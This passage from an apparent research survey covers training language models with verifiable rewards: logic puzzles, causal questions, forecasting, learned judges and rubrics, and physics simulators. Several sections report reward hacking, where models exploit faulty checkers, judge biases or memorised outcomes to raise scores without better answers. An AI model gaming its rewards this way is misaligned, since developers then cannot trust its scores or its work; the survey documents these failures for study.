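Training on logic might help with maths even if training on maths does little for logic. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight and her claim that Bob is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. Bob is therefore a knave, so Ann's statement is true and she is a knight. A program can generate any number of such puzzles, make them harder by adding characters, and check the answers with certainty.

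Training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters from 19% to 89%. The model also did better on maths competitions it had not trained on, with relative gains of 125% on AIME and 38% on the easier AMC. However, a relative gain of 125% could mean a rise from only 4% to 9%.

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used 35 kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, ciphers and minesweeper. The next table compares the paper's models with the base models and with Qwen's own versions, which had ordinary instruction training. BBEH is a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

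| Model size | Test | Base model | After logic puzzles | After ordinary instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 7 billion | MATH500 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| 7 billion | BBEH | 3.8 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| 32 billion | MATH500 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| 32 billion | BBEH | 3.3 | 25.5 | 17.5 |

Training on puzzles improved both base models on every test shown. It helped more than ordinary instruction training on the competition problems of AIME, but no more on MATH500, which has many easier problems. On BBEH, the smaller model did worse with puzzle training than with ordinary instruction training, while the larger model did better. Liu and colleagues modelled some of their puzzles on BBEH tasks, so the larger model's advantage comes partly from practice on similar tasks.

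The maths scores of Qwen models are easy to raise. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training a Qwen model on maths, science, logic or puzzles rapidly improved its MATH500 score. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which even random or wrong rewards produced gains, particularly in Qwen models. Logic training may therefore improve maths scores largely by bringing out skills the model had already learned. Both Logic-RL and SynLogic started from Qwen models, so it is unclear how far their results apply to other models.

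Liu and colleagues provide a better test of whether adding logic helps. They trained one 32-billion-parameter model on maths and code and another on maths, code and puzzles for the same number of steps. Adding puzzles raised the BBEH score from 18.5% to 28.6%. Other scores rose by only 1.2 points in programming, 2.3 in graduate-level science and 1.3 on AIME, where 1.3 points is less than half a question out of 30. The puzzles did not lower any of these scores, even though they took up some of the training that would otherwise have gone to maths and code.

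Evidence on whether training on puzzles improves programming is mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzles helped a 7-billion-parameter model with maths but not with coding. Liu and colleagues found that a model of the same size learned more from each coding problem when its training also included puzzles. Neither result provides much evidence about whether puzzles improve ordinary reasoning, such as deciding which of two witnesses to believe.

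### Cause and effect

Questions about cause and effect are closer to everyday judgement, because people often need to know what will happen if they act. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied these questions in a strict mathematical form in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each problem lists ten yes-or-no variables, the causal links between them, and all the relevant probabilities. The model must calculate another probability to within 0.01.

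A smaller example shows the three kinds of question they used. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the grass gets wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days.

*Association* concerns what an observation tells you. If the grass is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

*Intervention* concerns the effect of an action. If you wet the grass with a hose, the chance of rain is still 20%.

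*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, if the grass was wet today, would it have been wet without rain? Given that the grass was wet, there is a 31% chance that the day was dry and a 69% chance that it rained. If it rained, there is a 10% chance that the grass would have been wet anyway, assuming that whatever wets it on dry days is independent of rain. The total probability is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 38%.

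Lu and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, using either reinforcement learning with reasoning or supervised fine-tuning on the final answers. For the two larger sizes, reinforcement learning worked better on association and intervention, and training on one kind of question carried over better to the other kinds. Supervised fine-tuning worked better on all three kinds at 3 billion parameters, and on counterfactuals at every size when models had trained on them.

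Before reinforcement learning, the smallest model tried to calculate its answers but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it usually answered without calculating, probably because its calculations had earned so few rewards. The larger models, which already got some calculations right, learned to handle one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one huge sum. They also made fewer mistakes such as treating an action as an observation.

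Some of the larger models' advantage came from reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning added to it by improving that reasoning. On association and intervention, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step with no extra training beat the fine-tuned model that answered immediately.

### Forecasting real events

Of the tasks that can be measured, forecasting is the closest to real-world judgement. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence, and the forecast can later be checked against what happened, although the outcome may not be known for months.

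Researchers often mark forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − z)², where p is the forecast probability and z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. It scores 0.09 if the bank cuts them and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. If the true chance is q, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first part, so the best policy is to report the true chance. A reward based only on picking the right side of 50% would give forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

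*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as a reward for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. One version of the reward treated a missing forecast as the worst possible forecast, and another treated it as a forecast of 50%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from this kind of training at 5–10%. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18.

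Results from 2026 also favour training on outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained model had a better Brier score than the starting model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that the benefit of training on resolved events extended to 293 questions that people had written for other purposes on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on real outcomes for eight consecutive days, and the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved.

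A model's forecasting score can improve without better reasoning about each event. The trained models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* also gave low probabilities more often than the starting model did. If most of the events in such questions never happen, a model can improve its score by becoming more sceptical about all of them, even if it understands subjects such as central banks no better than before. This is still a useful lesson, and good human forecasters learn it too.

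*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that repeated training on the same questions can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Each training question has only one recorded outcome, so a model that remembers it earns the highest reward by claiming certainty. Memory can also distort tests. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the answers to resolved questions may be in a model's pretraining data, and recommends testing on events that were still undecided when training ended.

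All these comparisons measure what a model gains from practice at forecasting. They do not show whether reasoning training or maths improves a model's forecasts. The results therefore support the idea of making more real-world judgements checkable, but they provide little evidence that skill at maths turns into good judgement. Forecasting is also only part of judgement, since someone can accurately estimate the chance of a rate cut without knowing whether a cut would be wise.

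### Missing knowledge or a different pattern of reasoning

Maths training may do little for medicine because the model lacks medical knowledge, or because medical questions require a different pattern of reasoning.

A lack of medical knowledge could explain some of the medical results. MedQA questions rely heavily on remembered facts, while PubMedQA questions normally come with a research abstract that contains the relevant evidence. In the three main runs by Hu, Zhu and colleagues, every MedQA score fell and every PubMedQA score rose, as one might expect if training improves reasoning but adds no facts. This evidence is weak because the MedQA score varied so much between two similar maths runs.

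Maths-trained models fail at zebra puzzles even though the clues contain everything the solver needs, so a lack of facts can't explain the failure. The causal problems also state every relevant probability, yet reinforcement learning did little to improve answers to counterfactual questions. The usual way to answer these is to build two linked copies of the causal diagram, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Lu and colleagues found no attempt to do this in the answers they examined. Describing the method in the prompt barely changed accuracy, so the models needed practice at it as well as a description.

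Hu, Zhu and colleagues favour the explanation based on patterns of reasoning and tried to measure it. They had one model answer 1,470 test questions and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculation or checking. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in two subjects, using a measure called Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps of kind i in the two subjects, and J is 0 when the shares are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and the subjects that need more knowledge, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. Maths and code therefore have the most similar mix of steps, which fits the transfer between them.

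The measure explains the other results less well. J is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on other subjects helped with maths when maths training did not reliably help with them. The average divergence between two of the knowledge tests was 0.19, almost the same as between maths and code, yet training on such subjects did not improve the knowledge scores overall. The labels may be too coarse. Planning a proof and planning a course of treatment both count as planning, but someone who is good at one may not know how to begin the other.

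A more direct test would be to ask a model the same medical questions with and without the necessary facts, before and after maths training. If the training helped only when the facts were supplied, missing knowledge would be the main obstacle. If it helped in neither case, the model would probably need practice at medical reasoning itself.

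## Exact checks compared with learned rewards and rubrics

When a model trains on maths with an exact checker, its scores may rise because of the subject, because the marking is exact, or because it is practising on its own answers. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the prompts and the reward independently.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each. They used PPO for the same number of updates on every copy. In PPO, a second network predicts the reward, and training strengthens the answers that earn more than predicted.

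One set of prompts contained competition maths problems. A second had questions from the web with known answers, mostly in science and engineering. The third had chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of these requests concerned maths or statistics. A rule-based checker marked the maths answers, and a small language model compared the replies to the web questions with the known answers. In other runs, a reward model scored the whole reply without seeing a reference answer.

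The table shows percentage scores. MATH500 and AIME test maths, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model picks the tested model's reply over one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
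| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Model-based checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on maths with a checker. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same maths problems lowered the score by only one point. Most of the gain on this test therefore did not require maths problems or exact checks.

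The quality of open-ended answers depended much more on the training. The chat-trained model scored 61.2% on AlpacaEval, about twice the score of the model trained on maths with a checker. Training with the reward model on maths problems alone did not produce this gain, probably because good answers to a maths problem differ little except in the final result. Maths training raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but the base model was a poor starting point. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran to the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training.

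The checker-trained copy seems to have an edge on AIME, the hardest of these maths tests, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% for the chat-trained copy. The gap is about two problems out of 90, and two runs of the same mixed set-up differed by 1.5 points. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the chat-trained copy scored higher on AIME, 15.7% to 13.5%.

Training a model on its own answers (on-policy training) may matter more than the subject or the checker. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the MATH500 score to 46.2% when the data was 5,000 chat conversations and to 65.8% when it was 5,000 maths solutions. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that on-policy training transfers better.

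### Combining a checker with a reward model

Developers can also use both rewards. In two of the runs, half the prompts were maths and half were chat. When the reward model scored everything, the trained model reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. When a checker scored the maths half instead, it reached 81.0% and 46.5%, so the checker helped slightly with maths but reduced the gain in open-ended quality.

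Other runs used the two rewards in sequence. Training on maths with a checker, then on chat with the reward model, gave 83.2% on MATH500, the highest score in the study, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. The reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. Both models had twice as much training as the others, which may explain some of the improvement in maths.

### Objections to the comparison

The reward model's scores may still have reflected correctness without an answer key, because the people whose preferences it learned often prefer correct answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their results therefore show that a rough estimate of correctness can replace an exact check in this setting, not that correctness doesn't matter.

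The base model also knew a lot of maths already, solving 71.6% of MATH500 before any reinforcement learning. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised this to 76.4%, which suggests that training mostly brought out existing skills. Learning to answer in the right form explains little of the maths gain, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% after training on either maths or chat. Learning the right form may explain more of the programming gain, since the model's HumanEval score rose from 7.3% after one pass through the maths problems to 81.1% by the fifth.

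Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct support only part of the conclusion. Both methods produced similarly small gains on MATH500, where the score rose from 43.6% to 46.8% with maths and a checker and to 47.2% with chat and the reward model. On Arena-Hard, which measures open-ended quality, the score rose from 26.0% to 45.9% with chat but only to 27.2% with maths.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, which carry no information about correctness. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded matching a wrong answer. Random and incorrect rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

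They attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how much each step can change a token's probability, which leaves more room for tokens that are already likely. With a 20% limit, a token can rise from 60% to 72%, but a rare one only from 1% to 1.2%. They argue that this strengthens habits the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often writes a solution as code without running it, which tends to go with better answers. With spurious rewards, the share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

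This explanation is disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the limit provides no useful learning signal by itself, although it makes answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depended sharply on whether the prompt told the model to solve a maths problem, even when the question itself was random tokens. The instruction may elicit useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

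Memorised test questions may also contribute. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and a Llama model did so for 3.8%. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also interprets the effect as recall of memorised answers.

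Part of the improvement may come from a starting score that was too low. Graphcore Research's summary of the work, *Spurious Rewards*, notes that critics put the untrained model's score on MATH-500 at 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that higher score, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. The experiments therefore show that these models' scores rise easily, though correct rewards still raise them more than random rewards do.

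Yin and colleagues did not include a run with random rewards, so their study can't show how much of the maths gain depended on the reward. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the models trained on maths, web questions and chat all beat the base model on the 2026 AIME exam when given few attempts, and that exam took place after Qwen3's release.

### Learning from a teacher instead of a checker

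A model can also learn from its own answers with no checker or reward model. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model rates each token in it:

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the reward is ln 4, or about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is about −1.39.

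*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems that a teacher model solved in all four attempts with problems it failed in all four. Student models trained on either set reached nearly the same accuracy. They seem to have learned how the teacher reasons, which can be useful even when its answer is wrong.

The subject of the prompts mattered little when teacher and student came from the same base model. Training on maths prompts brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming, and training on code or science prompts did the same for maths. When the teacher came from a different base model, code prompts were clearly better than maths prompts for improving programming. Weaknesses transferred too. One teacher, a maths specialist, was worse at science than its student, and learning from it lowered the student's science score with both maths and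 science prompts.

The study shows that a student can pick up skills from a same-origin teacher without a checker, but the teacher may have needed one to develop those skills. The same-origin teachers had typically acquired theirs through reinforcement learning, usually on maths.

### Checking answers by meaning

Rule-based checkers reject far more correct answers outside maths, where the wording varies more. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers accept 86–93% of correct maths answers on average but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions.

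*General-Reasoner* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, so its developers could train on checkable questions from many subjects. According to *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent checks its search assistant's output with exact matching for simple answers, learned models for answers with several valid wordings, and tests for code.

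Training on a wider range of checkable questions does not seem to improve open-ended replies much. In Yin and colleagues' tests, General-Reasoner-4B scored 16.1% on AIME, better than any of their own models. But on AlpacaEval it scored only 30.3%, about the same as the model trained on maths alone, although General-Reasoner-4B had trained on 46 times as many prompts.

Model-based checkers also make more mistakes of the dangerous kind. In one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The effect on training depends partly on

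J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors are random, the language model provides a training signal a little over half as strong as the checker's. The weaker signal mostly slows learning. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions reduced a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model's training collapsed when 30% were flipped.

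Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a deliberately faulty checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In another, a judge tended to approve replies that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

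*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) avoids using a judge model by rewarding the model being trained for giving a high probability to the reference answer after its reasoning. The method matched or beat model-based checkers on several tests. But it requires a reference answer, so it can't help with requests that have no single right reply.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

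For requests with many acceptable replies, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. A judge model then checked the trained model's replies against these criteria. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total for all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

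Suppose someone asks, "My father has taken ibuprofen for a week and now his stools are black. What should he do?" Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. Reply A warns of this, tells him to stop taking ibuprofen and sends him for urgent care. Reply B tells him to stop taking ibuprofen, explains that iron tablets can also turn stools black, and advises him to mention any blood thinners at his next appointment. A short rubric might score them like this:

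| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding and advises urgent care | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Says to stop taking ibuprofen | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Brings up blood thinners | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mentions iron tablets | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids suggesting a similar painkiller | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total out of 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both replies get a reward of 0.72, although Reply B could lead to the father's death. Every mark in the table is correct, so a better judge would not help. The problem is that adding up the weights lets several minor points offset the most important one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but it makes the reason for a score harder to trace.

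Several rewards were tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The scores come from 1,000 conversations kept out of training.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the reply with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
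| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised scores by 7.8 points, and using one to write a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench also favours rubric training because it scores replies with rubrics, and the researchers used the same judge model for training and testing. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check, and rubric training beat scoring without a rubric there too, by about 7% in relative terms.

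*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using checkers for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise faulty steps in a maths solution that would pass a check of its final answer.

### How judges and rubrics fail

Specific criteria make it easier for judges to agree. In *CAPE*, Ball (2025) had five people assess 500 model outputs and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.42 when they judged whether medical advice was good, 0.73 when they checked whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them, and 0.98 when they ran an explicit written policy. These are one company's own figures, and the narrower question is a different one, because advice can recommend only approved drugs and still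 be bad.

Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence, because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In another study, 18 judges were between 56% and 85% accurate on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, where guessing would give 50%.

Training can make a judge's errors more common. Early in training, a weak judge of medical answers was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met, and this later rose to 65%. The error rate showed no such rise with a strong judge. But even with the strong judge, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts, so the trained model had met the criteria while getting worse in ways they did not cover.

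Such problems may take time to appear. When researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Models rewarded for matching their own most common answer can improve at first, but in long runs on large training sets they collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. Exact checks can prevent some of this damage. In one study, requiring a Lean proof of the most common answer produced an average score of 35.40%, almost the same as the 35.56% from training with an answer key.

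Yin and colleagues' main runs had 60 rounds of training. Rounds differ in size between studies, but 60 may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. An exact check could therefore matter more in commercial developers' much longer training runs.

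## Training on physics and simulation

A physics simulator can calculate the answers to questions about real things, such as falling blocks and planets. These can be used to mark an AI system's answers, like an answer key in maths, but they may be wrong because the simulator can misrepresent the world.

### What a simulator can check

Suppose an AI system calculates that a feather dropped from 20 metres lands after 2.0 seconds. A program can check the derivation against the equation for free fall, t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It can also simulate the fall and compare the times. If the simulator leaves out air resistance, the answer passes both checks, although a real feather takes much longer. Someone has to drop a feather and time it to find the mistake. Passing a simulator's check therefore shows that an answer fits the simulator's assumptions,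 which only measurement can test.

Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions by adding circular motions. Their predictions would have matched a simulator built on the same theory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) describes how Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations, which were about ten times more accurate than earlier ones, to replace the circles with ellipses in the 17th century.

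Simulators do have one advantage over most maths checkers, which is that they can give partial credit. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve equations for heat, waves and fluids. Such a program can run without errors and still be badly wrong, for example because it moves forward in time steps that are too large. The checker gives no reward to a program that crashes or returns unusable output. Otherwise the reward depends partly on

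exp(−error/T)

where the error is the relative difference from a reference solution and T sets how strict the marking is. If T is 0.1, an error of 5% earns 0.61 and an error of 20% earns 0.14. A second factor checks how nearly the solution satisfies the original equation. The full reward reduced errors by 38% compared with rewarding any program that ran properly. Training on eight families of equations also helped with some equations the model had not practised, though the researchers call this transfer selective. The reference solutions are themselves numerical approximations, so even this checker compares one calculation with another.

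### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately but did not explain them. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting one star, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its training data contained 20 billion tokens of coordinates but no masses or forces. The model predicted new orbits very well. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed still.

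The researchers then tested how the model generalised from a few examples, using what they call an *inductive bias probe*. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the *state*, which determines what happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. If the model had organised what it learned around the state, it would have given similar answers for similar states. Instead it often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

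In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. They then used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. The table shows the results for five samples of solar systems. The masses of the two bodies are m₁ and m₂, and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
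|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the five laws resembles Newton's. A simple method with access to the true state led to the right law in all five samples, so the task was possible. The model also failed after retraining on pairs of bodies with more similar masses.

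The results show that the model's force predictions followed no consistent law, which is a serious failure for a model that predicts orbits so accurately. They don't show that the model had five theories of gravity. When predictions are poor, symbolic regression fits a formula partly to their errors, so a different sample can produce a completely different formula.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a model often produced one with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal next moves as the real board. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict moves.

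### Replies to the orbit experiment

Fine-tuning changes a model, so the test may have destroyed the knowledge it was meant to detect. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with the model's weights frozen. They used a *linear probe*, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of numbers the model computes internally. On orbits unlike those in training, the estimates had a correlation above 0.90 with Newton's inverse-square law, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

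They also found that fine-tuning made the model discard quantities that change during an orbit, such as distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This could explain why three of the five formulas above contain a mass but no distance.

However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues gave this as one reason for testing behaviour instead. The two results are compatible if the model contained information about forces but could not use it for a new task. Knowledge that fine-tuning erases is of little use to a developer who plans to fine-tune the model.

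In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, it had no information about which bins were close together, and even after training it represented space only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

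They therefore gave a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new model still wasn't biased towards Newton's approach. When it could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the forces less well (about 0.9). When the model could use only the last two positions, the probe recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipses less well.

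Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration comes from the force, so a model that is given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The model that used ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's approach here, even though Newton's applies to many more problems. The researchers got a Newtonian model by building in the physical assumption that two positions are enough to predict the next. They also gave every star the same mass. If the masses varied, as in the original experiment, two positions would not be enough to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star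 pulls on its planet.

*From Kepler to Newton* therefore undermines the claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian forces, but it supports the narrower point that a model can predict accurately without learning them. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models trained on video, which spread information about motion across many internal dimensions instead of representing it with a few simple variables.

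### Language models trained on physics problems

Unlike the orbit model, a language model has usually been trained on text that includes Newton's laws, so physics training can concentrate on using them. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated practice questions with MuJoCo, a program that simulates moving objects. Their system assembled random scenes from parts such as pulleys, blocks and springs, simulated them, and turned the results into questions such as "What is the velocity of block A at time 3 s?" An answer within 5% of the simulated value earned a reward.

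A model could answer some questions correctly using incorrect physics. For example, if a block sits on a sliding wedge, a model might treat the two as a single object and still get the right number. The researchers simulated each scene again with a part removed or a joint glued, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same, which removed about 15% of the questions. Training with this filter raised the smallest model's score on International Physics Olympiad mechanics problems from 5.7% to 13.2%, compared with 7.1% without it.

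The table shows the Olympiad results for all five models. The numbers in the first column are billions of parameters.

| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The test has only 77 questions, so most of these gains amount to three or four more correct answers, but every model improved. The 32-billion-parameter model's score also rose from 34.4% to 52.3% on mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam, many of which resemble the simulated scenes. Fine-tuning this model on 200,000 solutions from stronger models lowered its Olympiad score to 15.9%, which fits Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation.

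It is less clear that physics questions were necessary. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare their best score, 40.0%, with 24.7% and 25.5% for two models trained on maths. But both maths models were built on the weaker Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, which scored about the same, 25.2%, when trained on simulated physics. Simulated physics raised the smallest model's score to 13.2%, compared with 10.0% for training on 17,000 maths problems. Even there, maths alone produced more than half of the gain that physics did, so much of what the models learned may have been careful calculation.

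*P1-VL* (2026) reports gains in a much larger model that can also read diagrams. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on 13 recent physics olympiads from 33.9 to 39.3, slightly above GPT-5's 37.4. These scores cover only the theoretical papers, not the experimental ones, in which contestants take measurements.

Models do worse when they have to write code for physical animations. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026), OpenAI's o3 averaged 15.9% accuracy on this task, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 12.7%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Some of the failures may be mistakes in drawing or programming rather than in physics.

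### Testing the "first principles" claim

A model can apply a physical law when a question calls for it, yet fail to use it when the question doesn't mention it. An olympiad problem is clearly about physics and usually provides the relevant quantities. Reasoning from first principles about an unfamiliar problem is harder because the model has to work out which principles apply.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, along with numbers for ten of them, and asked for the other 440 numbers. They told the model it was a physics expert but did not tell it that the numbers were gravitational forces.

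Someone who guessed that the numbers are forces that follow an inverse-square law could fill in the rest from a single example. At one position in the published prompt, the squared distance from the star is about 728 and the force is 0.0000291, so their product is 0.0212. At the last position, the squared distance is about 657, so the force should be 0.0212/657, or 0.0000323.

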